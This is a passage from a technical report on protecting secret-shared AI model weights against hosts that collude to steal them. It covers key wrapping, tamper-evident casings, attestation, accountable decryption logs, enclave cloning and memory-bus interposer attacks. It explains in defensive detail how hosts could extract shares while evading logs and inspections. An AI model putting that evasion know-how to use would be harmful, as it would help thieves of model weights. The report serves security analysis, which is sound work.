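### A short key that stands for terabytes

An advantage of a large share is that it takes a long time to steal through a narrow leak. If a side channel reveals one bit per second, a 1 TB share would take about 250,000 years to leak, but the 32-byte key that wraps it would take only 4 minutes and 16 seconds. Even at one bit per hour, the key would leak in about 11 days.

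Wrapping solves the storage problem by reducing the secret part to a small key. But the host already has the wrapped file on its disk, so it needs only the key, and the size of the share no longer protects against the host. An outside thief still has to copy both the file and the key, and the owner may notice a transfer of several terabytes if it leaves through a monitored network.

Storing shares in the larger 64-bit format adds little protection, even if a thief has to copy the share itself. If the weights are 8-bit integers, the thief needs only the lowest 8 bits of each 64-bit number, because adding those bits from the two shares, wrapping at 256, gives the weight. Copying 1 TB from each host is therefore enough, however large the shares are in memory.

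**Generating a share from a seed.** With additive sharing, all but one of the shares are random numbers. The owner could generate them from short seeds using a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. With two hosts, the owner sends host A a 32-byte seed and host B the weights minus the stream. Host A's share then takes up 32 bytes instead of 8 TB, while host B's still takes up 8 TB.

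The same trick makes the comparison keys small enough to use. Pentyala and colleagues explain that a seed, with a short correction for each of 63 steps, replaces a plain table that would need 2^63 entries for one comparison.

A seed fits in any HSM, but an HSM is far too slow to expand it into 8 TB of numbers and compute with them. If the HSM sends the seed to the server instead, the host can copy it. An enclave could expand the seed at startup and then delete it, but it would need the seed again after every restart.

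Seeds also make pooling easier. Host A has to send host B a key and a file of at least 1 TB if its share is wrapped, but only 32 bytes, few enough to write on paper, if the share is generated from a seed. Host A's share also loses its perfect secrecy, since an attacker with unlimited computing power could in theory try every seed. An owner that wants the size of the shares to make pooling harder should use truly random shares.

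### Making the key large on purpose

Cryptographers have also tried the opposite approach of making the secret too large to extract quickly. The bounded-retrieval model assumes that an attacker can run any program on the machine that holds the secret, but can send out only a limited amount of data. A scheme is secure in this model if that amount isn't enough to break it.

In 2016 Mihir Bellare, Daniel Kane and Phillip Rogaway proposed a practical version called big-key encryption, in which the key might be a terabyte of random bits. To encrypt a message, the computer uses a fresh random number to choose a few hundred positions in the big key, hashes the bits at those positions into an ordinary short key, and encrypts the message with that. It stores the random number unencrypted with the result so that decryption can derive the same short key. Each message requires reading only a tiny part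 of the big key, but a thief can't predict which part the next message will use.

Suppose a thief has copied half of a key's bits. At each random position, the thief either has the bit or guesses it, and is right three times out of four on average. For 300 positions, the chance of getting them all right is (3/4)^300, or less than one in 10^37. A thief who instead stores a summary of the whole key can do better. Bellare, Kane and Rogaway's main result limits how much better, and designers can use it to work out how many positions to read.

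Using a big key to wrap a weight share runs into three difficulties:

- **The short key is still there.** If the owner encrypts the share as a single message, one 32-byte key opens all of it, and a thief can steal that key while the enclave is using it. Splitting the share into pieces of 1 KB, each with its own key, raises the amount to steal to 256 GB. But then unwrapping an 8 TB share takes 2.4 trillion scattered reads of the big key. That might be acceptable once, at startup, but not for every token.
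- **The big key needs somewhere to live.** It doesn't fit in an HSM. An enclave without permanent storage would have to receive it again after each restart, over a connection that itself uses short keys.
- **The hardware uses short keys of its own.** The share crosses from the CPU to the GPU under ordinary short keys, as Gu and colleagues found. A host could record the encrypted transfer and steal one of those keys later.

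The owner can fix the first of these at some cost in speed. The other two would require changes to the enclave hardware.

The other option is to skip the big key and treat the share itself as the large secret. The enclave would hold the share in readable form, and something outside the enclave would limit how much data could leave. But big-key encryption works because legitimate use reads only a few hundred positions of the key, whereas running a model can read billions of weights for each token. An attacker who controls the program inside the enclave can therefore read the share as fast as normal inference does. A Rubin GPU can read its entire memory in 15 milliseconds, so the limit on outgoing data would be the only protection.

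Such a limit on output is practical for a whole model in one enclave, because text needs little bandwidth. MiniMax-M2.7 produced about 2,500 tokens per second on eight GPUs in the Blackwell benchmark. At 4 bytes per token, that is 10 KB per second. A thief who used all of that output to smuggle out a 1 TB model would need about three years.

Hosts that compute on shares must exchange much more data. In the test by Pentyala and colleagues, each server sent more than six times the size of a 64-bit share for a single prediction when the weights were secret. Any limit on outgoing traffic that let the protocol run would also allow the whole share to leave during one prediction. The protocol's messages look random by design, so a network monitor couldn't tell them from a stolen share.

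## Physical traces from tamper-evident and self-erasing casings

A host that can't extract its share of the weights through software can try to open the machine. A tamper-evident casing is meant to show afterwards that it was opened, while a tamper-responding casing detects the opening and erases the secrets inside.

### How a casing turns an intrusion into a trace

The cheapest option is a seal, such as a numbered sticker across the edge of a lid or a wire loop through its fastenings. The manufacturer can also coat the chips themselves in hard, opaque resin, so that an attacker who drills, scrapes or dissolves it leaves marks. Seals and coatings need no power, but they reveal tampering only when someone inspects them.

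A conductive mesh can trigger an immediate response to tampering. It is a long, thin wire that runs back and forth across the inside of the casing, with gaps too narrow for a drill. A circuit constantly measures the wire's resistance, which rises towards infinity if the wire is cut and drops if neighbouring stretches short-circuit.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes further sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage and temperature. Temperature matters because very cold memory chips keep their contents for a while after losing power. An attacker could freeze the device, cut the power and read the secrets before they are lost.

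If a short master key in battery-powered memory encrypts everything else the device stores, a circuit only has to wipe that key when a sensor trips. This works well for an encrypted share on a disk, but less well for a share in unencrypted GPU memory, because the alarm would also have to cut the GPU's power and keep the attacker out until the memory's contents had faded.

Batteries shorten the device's life and make it more sensitive to its environment, according to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022). The alternative is a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences. In a PUF enclosure, the device measures the electrical properties of its mesh at startup and calculates the key from them, so it doesn't need to store the key while the power is off. Drilling changes the measurements, so the device can no longer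 calculate the right key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring PUFs for AI chips partly for this reason.

Temperature also changes the measurements, so the device has to correct small errors before it calculates the key. If it corrects too much, it will also remove the effect of a small hole. Petrie and Aarne add that calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so a PUF may still need active sensors.

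### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

The US government standard FIPS 140-3 sorts cryptographic devices into four security levels. The standard itself, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), is short and takes its physical requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. The testing company atsec (2019) summarises them as follows:

| Level | Main physical requirements |
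|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, and an opaque covering or enclosure |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, a response when someone opens a cover or door, protection from direct probing, and either protection against abnormal temperature and voltage or tests of how the device behaves under them |
| 4 | An envelope that detects tampering and responds to it, protection against abnormal temperature and voltage, and measures against deliberately induced faults |

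Seals at Levels 3 and 4 must also have unique identifiers (atsec, 2024), so a host can't just replace a broken seal with another of the same type.

For weight shares, the important difference is between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 device must respond when someone opens a cover or door, but its walls may rely only on strong material to resist drilling. A Level 4 device has tamper detection on every side. A draft of the standard (NIST, 2009) describes the goal as a high probability of detecting penetration from any direction, followed by immediate erasure of all unencrypted secrets. The draft recommends Level 4 for places with no physical protection. If the host is the attacker, its own data centre is such a place.

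Few products reach Level 4. Petrie and Aarne counted four in 2025, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of them, although an older IBM device did fall to an attack. The manufacturers reveal little about how their casings work, so outsiders can't judge them easily. Buyers should also check which version of the standard a certificate refers to, because certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, are now on a historical list, according to Entrust's *What Is FIPS 140-3?*

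A certificate shows that a device meets the standard, but NIST warns that this is not enough to ensure the device is secure. NIST makes the device's operator responsible for providing security that the owner of the information finds acceptable, and for weight shares the operator is the host.

### What the host can undo

An erased random key is a durable trace because the host can't recreate it. If the device used that key to sign messages, it can't sign them any more, so the weight owner might not need to visit to notice the erasure. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each AI chip frequently send an "all OK" signal and that somebody investigate when the signal stops.

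However, if the device erases its key in time, the host doesn't get the share. The owner most needs to know about thefts in which the attacker gets past the sensors, but in those cases the device may erase nothing and keep sending "all OK". Because a self-erasing casing mainly records failed attempts, it also has to show marks of entry to record successful ones.

A host can buy the same type of device elsewhere and practise on units that don't hold a share. The owner would then see only the final attempt, and not the failed ones that could have been useful evidence.

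The traces also differ in how easily the host can remove them or find an innocent explanation:

| Trace | Can the host undo it? | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | Often, with a copy or by careful removal | Repair or rough handling |
| Hole in a casing or coating | Sometimes, by filling it, though X-rays may still show it | Accidental damage |
| Erased key | No | Flat battery, power fault, heat or cold |
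| Tamper record inside the device | Only by defeating the device's protections | Depends on which sensor tripped |
| Missing or destroyed device | No | Fire, theft or mistaken disposal |

A host that extracts every secret could also load them into a second device with an undamaged casing and show that one to an inspector. Unique seals make this harder if the owner recorded them beforehand. A PUF in the casing makes it harder still, because a new casing would produce a different key.

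Some designs destroy the chip as well as its secrets. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that apply a damaging voltage to the chip, and a more experimental method that burns it with a reactive material called nanothermite. A burnt chip is hard to hide, but a false alarm would destroy expensive hardware. Destroying the chip does little to protect a share that the alarm has already erased. Petrie and Aarne propose destruction mainly to stop people from using an AI chip after they have removed its restrictions.

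### How often seals fail

The best-known tests of seals come from Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Defeating a seal meant opening it and then resealing it, with the original or a copy, so that inspectors following the usual procedure would notice nothing wrong. In 1997 Johnston and Anthony Garcia reported that the team had found fast, cheap, low-tech ways to defeat all 94 kinds of seal it studied, some commercial and some developed by the government, and that the more expensive seals weren't reliably better.

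These results show what a skilled attacker can do, but they don't measure how often inspectors miss real attacks. Johnston and Garcia also thought that small, cheap changes to many of the seals, or to how people used them, would make the seals much better. Detection also depends on the inspection, since an inspector who compares a seal with a close-up photograph taken the day it was installed is more likely to notice tampering than one who only checks that the seal is there.

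The Princeton computer scientist Andrew Appel studied a case closer to a server in a data centre. New Jersey had put seals on its voting machines to stop people from opening them and replacing the software. Appel concluded in 2011 that the state's procedures for using the seals were not at all effective.

Petrie and Aarne also mention reports that people have broken some of the seals used to monitor nuclear materials. They still recommend seals for AI hardware, arguing that tampering with a large fraction of the chips in a data centre would be hard to hide. This reasoning suits their main purpose of verifying how a country or company uses thousands of chips. It is much weaker for weight shares, because a host may need to open only one machine.

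### Innocent alarms

A self-erasing device can also erase its secrets when nobody has attacked it. Manuals for commercial HSMs give several everyday causes:

- **Batteries.** IBM's manuals for its cryptographic cards warn that removing the batteries erases the secrets and leaves the card permanently unusable. A battery that runs flat can have the same effect.
- **Temperature and voltage.** Thales lists readings above or below the permitted range among the tamper events for its Luna HSMs. A cooling failure, a cold delivery van or a faulty power supply could cause one.
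- **Handling.** Thales also lists opening the chassis and removing the HSM card from its slot, both of which technicians may do during a repair.

The sensors that cause these alarms also defend against attacks, so designers can't just remove them. NIST's draft includes voltage and temperature among the Level 4 protections because attackers can use abnormal conditions to make a device reveal its secrets. Widening the permitted range would reduce false alarms but let attackers use more extreme conditions without setting off the alarm.

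The host also controls most of the innocent causes of erasure, because it runs the cooling and power supply and decides when to change the batteries. If an attack fails and the device erases its key, the host can switch off the air conditioning for an hour and blame the heat. A record of which sensor tripped first would help, since a cut mesh is harder to explain as an accident than overheating is. Manufacturers don't seem to publish false-alarm rates, so it is difficult to say how suspicious one erased key should be.

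### Ordinary servers have no such casing

Commercial self-erasing casings surround HSMs, which are too small to hold a share of a large model. Some enclaves can hold a share, but they run in ordinary servers. Technicians open these servers to replace memory, fans and network cards, and opening the lid doesn't erase the share.

The chip packages provide some protection because cutting one open would probably destroy the chip, as Gu and colleagues noted. But a CPU enclave uses memory modules that plug into sockets on the circuit board, so a technician can remove them without cutting anything.

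*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also says that the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach the highest of RAND's five security levels. The owner therefore has to choose between a small device with a strong casing and a large enclave with almost none.

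### A casing that moves

*Can't Touch This* (2022), by Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann, proposes protecting larger machines with an inertial HSM, in which a mesh spins quickly around a stationary computer. To patch or drill the mesh, an attacker must first stop it or build a tool that spins with it. A sensor on the mesh measures the acceleration caused by the rotation, and the device erases its secrets if the mesh slows down.

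Because the mesh moves, it can be coarser than a stationary one. Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype using ordinary circuit boards and an accelerometer made for cars. The mesh can also have gaps, which move past too quickly for an attacker to use and let air through to cool the computer. Power and data cables enter through the central shaft, which is the weak point because the mesh moves slowly there.

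The prototype demonstrated the principle but didn't contain an AI server. A rack 60 cm wide and 1.2 m deep would need a drum about 1.3 m across to spin around it. At 500 turns per minute, the drum's surface would move at about 126 km/h. A drum around a single server would be smaller and slower, but a data centre would still need to keep each one spinning for years, including during power cuts. Repairing anything inside would require stopping the mesh, which erases the secrets.

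Radio waves could do a similar job without moving parts. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes monitoring a whole computer by measuring how radio signals travel inside its case, since an object entering the case changes the signals. Petrie and Aarne point out that tests of the prototype had used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) continues this work with a surface that can change how it reflects the signals.

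### Secure enclosures for AI chips

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a casing for an AI chip, its memory and a small processor that checks how people use the chip. Tampering would wipe all the secrets, including the key used to sign the processor's reports. The tamper alarm would be separate from the processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

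The proposal mainly aims to let countries verify each other's AI development, but it also covers a use close to the one in this report, in which a developer runs its model on hardware that another country controls and that country can't extract the model. The casing would then have to resist a determined state. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably break the best casings available today, though they find it hard to estimate the cost per device.

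Petrie and Aarne suggest starting with tamper evidence that can be added to existing AI hardware. They estimate that adapting known methods would take 2 to 10 person-years, with usable results in one to three years. The work would include studying how data centres carry out maintenance, choosing seals, locks and cameras, and ideally hiring a team to try to defeat them. The estimate covers research and testing, but not the cost of fitting and inspecting the casings or the work on self-erasing casings that could stop a state. They give tamper resistance a lower priority in this project because they expect companies to develop it anyway to protect model weights.

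Suppose a share of the model weights is spread over 28 GPUs, each in its own casing. If a single CPU unwraps the whole share first, a host needs to break into only that CPU's enclave to get it. To make the host open all 28 casings, the share's owner would have to wrap each GPU's part under a separate key that only that GPU can obtain.

A tamper-evident casing has to let out the heat of the chips inside it. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so a rack of 72 can produce about 86 kilowatts. Petrie and Aarne consider several ways to remove this heat. A very thin casing could fit between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to conduct heat well. A larger casing could let air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The closed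 loop seems the safest of these because its coolant never crosses the wall, but it adds parts that can fail where technicians can't reach them.

An AI server needs power and very fast network connections, so the casing can't be completely closed. The network cables are safe if the hardware encrypts all data before it leaves the casing. How much computation this takes depends on where the casing ends. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 GPU and its neighbours would take the equivalent of about 3% of the computation the chip can perform, compared with about 11% for traffic between the GPU and its memory. This is a reason to put the memory inside the casing. A casing around a whole rack would also enclose the links between its GPUs, leaving only the outside connections to encrypt.

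Larger casings are easier to fit because they depend less on the design of each chip, but they contain more parts that can break. If each GPU had a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, a casing around eight GPUs would have a 34% chance of needing to be opened, and one around a rack of 72 GPUs would have a chance of more than 97%. The rack's seal would therefore be broken for ordinary repairs almost every year.

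Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a casing after closing it. They suggest including spare chips so the system can keep running after a few failures. Spare chips might suit weight shares, since even an 8 TB share would leave more than half of a Vera Rubin rack's GPUs free, before counting the one-time material. They don't help with a leaking pipe or a failed power supply. For those repairs, the owner could send a representative to watch, check the old seals, fit new ones, and then release the keys again.

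### Protecting the room instead

The *SL5 Standard*, by Thiergart and colleagues, combines requirements for the chips with strict control of the building around them. It requires tamper protection wherever a chip handles unencrypted data, including its computing cores and memory. Each organisation chooses the mechanism based on its own risk assessment, and the standard doesn't prescribe a particular mesh or casing. It also requires organisations to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

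The machines would be in rooms with continuous walls, intrusion alarms and double-door entrances. At least two authorised people would have to be present whenever anyone was inside. A repair technician without the highest clearance would need an escort, who would log everything the technician did. Cooling and repairs are easier than with a sealed server, because staff can open a machine without breaking the outer barrier. Cooling and power lines still have to pass through the walls without leaving gaps, and the draft lists how to isolate shared cooling and power systems as an open question.

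These rules protect an AI company from spies and disloyal employees, but less so from a host whose management wants the share, because both people in the room may work for that host. The standard also lets the company's own security chief certify the site. For weight shares, the owner would have to choose one of the two people and have someone independent certify the room.

Some of the rules would also make evidence harder to collect. Petrie and Aarne recommend cameras that record all day, but the draft bans cameras, microphones and all wireless devices from the protected rooms. As written, the wireless ban also seems to rule out radio-based tamper detection. Cameras outside the doors could still show who went in, but not which machine they opened.

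The task force wants AI companies to be able to meet its standard by 2028 or 2029. It doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available by then, and it warns that manufacturers need years to add security features. No test of a tamper-responding casing around a working AI server seems to have appeared in 2026, so there are no published figures for how often such a casing would miss an attack or raise a false alarm.

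## Traces from attestation reports and device-enforced logs

Servers that can hold a large share have no self-erasing casing, so the weight owner has to rely partly on digital evidence. Attestation reports describe the state of the host's machine, and a log can record each time the hardware uses a key. The owner receives both over the network, so nobody has to visit the host's building.

### What an attestation report contains

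An attestation report from one of AMD's server chips is about 1 KB long. According to Asad and colleagues, it includes:

- a fingerprint of the software that the virtual machine started with, which changes if even one byte of that software changes
- the versions of the chip's firmware, and the oldest version the machine can go back to
- security settings, such as whether debug mode is on and which fixes for known flaws are active
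- the chip's identity, a value unique to that processor
- 64 bytes that the virtual machine chooses itself

The last item shows that a report is fresh. The owner sends a random number as a challenge, and the virtual machine includes it in those 64 bytes. If the signed report contains that number, the host can't have saved the report earlier.

An attestation report may not identify the chip that produced it. Some cloud companies don't want customers to recognise individual machines, so AMD lets them sign reports with a key whose certificate omits the chip's identity. An owner that wants to know which machine holds a share should require reports signed with the chip's own key.

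### Which acts change a later report

An act by the host shows up in a later report only if it affects one of these fields:

| What the host does | Effect on a later report |
|---|---|
| Starts the enclave with a different program | The fingerprint changes |
| Turns on debug mode | A setting changes |
| Installs older firmware | The version number changes |
| Moves the share to another processor | The chip's identity changes, if the report includes it |
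| Starts another program after launch | None on AMD, but Intel's reports can cover later software |
| Exploits a bug in the running program | None |
| Runs a second copy of the enclave on the same chip | Same fingerprint and chip identity |
| Opens the server or moves it to another building | None |
| Records the memory traffic or uses a side channel | None |

Actions that do change the attestation report mostly fail to give the host access to the share, because the key manager does not release the key. As with self-erasing casings, the evidence is best for failed attempts.

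Current AMD firmware checks at startup whether the memory modules make two addresses lead to the same place, a trick attackers have used to get around the encryption. The attestation report shows whether the firmware completed this check. This result comes close to physical evidence, but the check doesn't look for equipment that only records memory traffic.

All of this assumes that the report is genuine, which it may not be if the host has stolen an attestation key.

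### Where the machine is

AMD and Intel rely on the data centre to keep physical attackers away from the machine. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attestation report doesn't show that the machine is in a data centre. A host could keep the machine in a private workshop and still pass every check.

Their solution uses a second security chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which many servers already have. The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own machines. The processor and the TPM each measure how the virtual machine started, and the verifier checks that the measurements match, which ties the attestation report to one of those machines. The researchers built this on Google's Intel servers. It doesn't yet work with AMD's reports, which don't cover software loaded after launch.

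Google now offers a simpler check. Intel's reports come with a certificate containing a number unique to the machine, and anyone can look up in Google's public registry whether that number belongs to a Google machine. Flashbots, a blockchain company whose researchers worked on *Proof of Cloud*, has added this lookup to its verification software. Intel has proposed a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner, which would work for any company and is described in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026).

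The lookup helps more when the host rents its machines than when it owns the data centre. If the host rents from Google, the lookup shows that the host probably can't open the machines, so a physical attack would need help from Google's staff. If the host owns the data centre, the lookup only confirms that the host, who is the suspect, has the machine. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud company wouldn't attack its own hardware because it would risk too much damage to its reputation. That may be true, but it is the same kind of assumption as non-collusion.

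### Making the device log every use

An attestation report describes the machine's state, but it doesn't list what the host has done with a key. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, designed a protocol that records each decryption request. He observes that nobody can detect whether someone who has both an encrypted file and its key has decrypted the file, so the key has to stay inside a device that uses it only if the request is in a log.

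The log is a Merkle tree, a structure already used to log website certificates. The log's operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating until one hash remains, called the root hash. Changing any entry changes the root hash. The operator can also produce two kinds of proof. A proof of presence shows that an entry is in the log with a given root hash. A proof of extension shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Both stay small as the log grows. For 300,000 entries, a proof of presence takes about 19 hashes, or roughly 600 bytes.

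The device stores the decryption key, a signing key and the last root hash it has seen. To decrypt something, the user of the device follows these steps:

1. Ask the device for its last root hash.
2. Add the decryption request to the log.
3. Get the new root hash from the log, with a proof that the request is present and a proof that the new log extends the old one.
4. Give the request, the new root hash and both proofs to the device.

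The device checks the proofs, decrypts, and replaces its stored root hash with the new one. The device and the log's readers can check the proofs themselves, so nobody has to trust the log's operator to keep it honestly.

### An example with a weight share

An owner that runs the key manager on its own machine already sees every request for a key. Ryan's protocol is useful when the device is at the host's site, for example because the owner has destroyed its original weights and doesn't want to store the keys either.

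Suppose host A has such a device, and the log has 40 entries. A power cut restarts A's server, so the enclave needs the wrapping key for its share again. The host adds entry 41, which contains the name of the share, the enclave's fingerprint, the chip's identity and the enclave's temporary public key. The device checks the proofs and releases the key. The owner reads entry 41 and compares it with the host's notice about the power cut.

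On Wednesday the host secretly starts a second enclave, perhaps to run the model for itself with another host. This enclave also needs the key, and the device won't release it without logging entry 42. No power cut or repair explains that entry, so the owner has reason to ask about it.

As Ryan describes it, his device returns the decrypted result to whoever made the request. Here that would be the host, which would then have the wrapping key. The device would also have to follow the key-release steps described earlier, so that only the enclave can read the key.

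The log records the release of the key, but not what happens to the share afterwards. An enclave might run for months after entry 41, and if the host extracts the share during that time, the log will have no new entry. A stricter version would log every request to the model, and each enclave would compute only if it had proof that the request was in the log. Hosts could then no longer run the model without leaving a record, and the owner wouldn't have to approve each query in advance. To protect users' privacy, the entries could be values that reveal only the number of requests, an option Ryan suggests. The owner could then compare that number with its customers' records.

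### Catching a forked log

The protocol so far has a gap, because the host might also run the log and could then keep two versions of it. The public version, which the owner reads, stops at entry 41. The private version, which the host shows only to the device, also has entry 42. Both versions only ever grow, so every proof is valid.

Ryan closes the gap by having the device sign its stored root hash together with a value that nobody could have predicted. The value could combine random numbers from all the users, or be the date and that day's closing figure from a stock exchange. In the example, the owner sends a random number and receives a signature on that number and the root hash for 42 entries. The owner's copy of the log has only 41 entries, so the owner asks for the missing entry and a proof of extension. The host can't produce the proof without revealing entry 42.

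The value has to be unpredictable so that the host can't get a signature in advance. If the host knew on Tuesday what Thursday's value would be, it could have the device sign that value together with Tuesday's root hash, make the secret request on Wednesday, and hand over the old signature on Thursday.

The host also can't repair the fork afterwards. The device accepts only logs that extend the last one it accepted, so after accepting the private entry 42, it will reject any log without that entry.

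Ryan's design guarantees that nobody can decrypt anything without leaving evidence in the log, unless they break the device. He leaves open who should make the device, but suggests a group of companies from different countries that all have a reputation to protect. The guarantee covers only what goes through the device. It is very useful against a host that uses the hardware as intended, but a host can break the hardware without creating a log entry.

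### When the device doesn't answer

A host that has forked the log can still refuse to pass on the owner's challenge. This can hide what the host did, but the owner will still see that the challenge went unanswered. Ryan says users who can't reach the log or the device should assume that the agreement has broken down.

An earlier system, *Pasture* (Kotla, Rodeheffer and colleagues, 2012), is even stricter when a device doesn't report. It lets people download encrypted files, such as rented films, and open them offline. A TPM in the user's computer makes a decryption key that works only after the TPM has recorded the access. A user who loses or destroys the computer automatically fails the audit, because otherwise anyone could open a file and then destroy the evidence.

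A missing answer is still ambiguous, since networks fail and servers break. A contract could help by setting a deadline, after which the owner refuses to release any more keys and sends an inspector. Long gaps between challenges also delay detection. If the owner sends one a day, a host that has made an unapproved request may have almost a day before anyone notices.

With *Pasture*, a user can also prove that they did not open a file. The key works only if the TPM's record reaches one particular state, and the user can permanently rule out that state by recording a deletion instead. Recording the deletion took as little as 20 milliseconds, compared with about 470 for opening a file. A weight owner could use the same method for standby hosts, which store a wrapped share in case another host fails. When its contract ends, a standby host could prove that it had never unwrapped the share and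 never would, but a host that has already used its share can't prove that it has no copies.

### The formal version and its speed

*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, by Li, Li and colleagues including Ryan, turns Ryan's idea into formal definitions and a working system called PORTEX. The definitions require that someone who decrypts against the rules can't escape detection, and that nobody can frame a person who followed the rules. The second requirement would protect hosts from a dishonest owner. Each log entry carries the signature of the party that asked for the key, so the owner couldn't invent an entry and blame the host. The proofs assume that nobody can forge signatures or alter the program inside the enclave.

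PORTEX runs on Intel SGX, whose enclaves protect a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. With 300,000 entries in the log, Li and colleagues report about 5.5 milliseconds for decryption and 69 milliseconds for finding the entry of someone who broke the rules. The 5.5 milliseconds doesn't seem to cover the whole exchange, because their separate timings for the steps of requesting a key add up to about 66 milliseconds. Either delay is short enough for weight shares, because keys are released only at startup, and even logging every request would add little to a computation that takes seconds. At one request every 10.6 seconds, the time *FuseFSS* needed for a short run, the log would reach 300,000 entries in about five weeks.

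Li and colleagues also consider what happens if someone breaks the enclave. In their scheme, inspectors pose as ordinary users, request keys and check that their requests appear in the log. This takes about 4 milliseconds and catches an enclave that has stopped logging properly, but it wouldn't catch one that leaves out only the host's own requests.

For that case, PORTEX makes each key depend on a random number that only the person requesting the key knows. If a broken enclave secretly makes its own key for the same message, that key will almost certainly be different, so two keys for one message prove that something went wrong. But somebody has to find the second key, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may not happen. Two hosts that unwrap their shares in private have no reason to show anyone the keys.

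### Clones of an enclave

Ryan's protocol also assumes that only one copy of the device exists. This is reasonable for an HSM, but an enclave is a program, and the host can start it twice. One copy could follow the public log and answer the owner's challenges while the other follows the private log and releases keys. If both copies have the same signing key, the owner can't tell which one answered.

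Copies of an enclave on the same SGX machine can easily have the same key. *No Forking Way* (Briongos, Soriente and colleagues, 2023) explains that every copy of a program on a machine has the same identity and can read the secrets that any other copy saved to disk. The paper examined 72 SGX applications and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including a key manager. None of the seven machine-learning applications was vulnerable, but the paper counted an attack only if it exploited data that the enclave stores and updates. That excludes a second copy that just runs the model for the host, which a weight owner would care about.

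The usual protection is a monotonic counter, a number in the hardware that can only go up. It stops a host from restarting an enclave with old data, because the number saved with the data no longer matches the counter. It doesn't necessarily stop two copies that run at the same time. Briongos and Soriente demonstrated this on a version of the application BI-SGX with a counter that other researchers had suggested as a fix. Suppose the counter is at 7. The attacker pauses the first copy after it raises the counter to 8, and the second copy then raises it to 9. Both copies then read the counter, get 9, and save different data under that number. In a 2026 extension of this work, *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, Briongos, Karame and colleagues add that SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud.

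Their own detector, CloneBuster, uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the chip use. Each enclave fills certain parts of the cache with data and repeatedly measures how long the data takes to read. A clone uses the same parts and pushes that data out, so the reads take longer. In tests, the detector scored up to 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, and it slowed the application by at most 4%. The host can trigger false alarms by filling the cache itself, but it can't easily hide a clone. CloneBuster detects only clones that run at the same time on the same machine, and it would need adapting for the larger enclaves that hold weight shares.

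Briongos and colleagues say that a complete defence needs a trusted third party, which is hard to find in most applications. Weight shares are an exception because the owner can be that party. Each time the owner releases a key to an enclave, it could also issue a new session number, and the other hosts' enclaves could accept messages only from the latest session. If host A is running session 12 and starts a clone that requests the key, the clone becomes session 13 and the original stops working. The owner also sees a restart that nobody reported. For this to work, the enclave must never save the key to disk, where a clone could read it without contacting the owner.

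A secret that keeps changing can reveal copies on other machines too. *DECIM* (Yu, Ryan and Cremers, 2017) describes an earlier method called drifting keys, in which a device regularly adds a random bit to its key. If a thief copies the key and also uses it, the two versions soon differ. After ten added bits each, the chance that they still match is 1 in 1,024. In *DECIM*'s own protocol, which protects messaging, a user's phone regularly creates a new encryption key, signs it with a long-term key and publishes it in a log. If someone steals the long-term key and uses it to publish a key of their own, the user's phone finds an entry it didn't make.

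### Why offline pooling escapes

All of these methods detect a copy when it takes part in the protocol again, by requesting a key, using an old session number or publishing an entry that conflicts with the original's. This works for messaging because a stolen long-term key is useful to the thief only if other people's devices accept it, whereas model weights are useful without anyone else's cooperation.

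Suppose two hosts extract their shares from their enclaves by recording memory traffic, then pool them and run the model offline. They don't need another key, so the log has no new entry. The original enclaves are still running with the same fingerprints and chip identities and current session numbers, and they sign the right root hash when the owner challenges them. Changing the shares regularly wouldn't help, because two shares copied on the same day still add up to the weights.

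The owner now receives much more than the protocol's messages. Extracting the shares could change what the owner receives, but nothing the hosts do with the shares afterwards can. *Pasture* has the same limit, and Kotla and colleagues explicitly leave data exchange between colluding users out of scope.

A thief who has copied fewer shares than the threshold still needs the other enclaves to run the model. If host A has broken its own enclave and copied its share but host B is honest, A can't run the model unless B's enclave answers its requests. If the enclaves log every request, each answer requires an entry in B's log. Once A and B have both extracted their shares, they can run the model without the protocol, so these log entries are no longer created.

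## Memory-bus attacks on enclaves and the traces they leave

Hosts that want to pool their shares offline must first extract them from their enclaves, and the best-documented physical method is to attack through the server's memory. Researchers published four such attacks between September 2025 and September 2026: Battering RAM, WireTap, TEE.fail and DDRop. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. The parts cost about $50 to $1,000, and the attacks leave very little evidence for a weight owner to find.

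### Why the memory bus is exposed

A processor can hold only a small part of an enclave's data at a time. The rest is stored in plug-in memory modules and travels to and from the processor over a set of electrical connections called the memory bus. The processor encrypts the data before it leaves the chip, so someone who taps the bus sees only encrypted data, but this encryption has two weaknesses.

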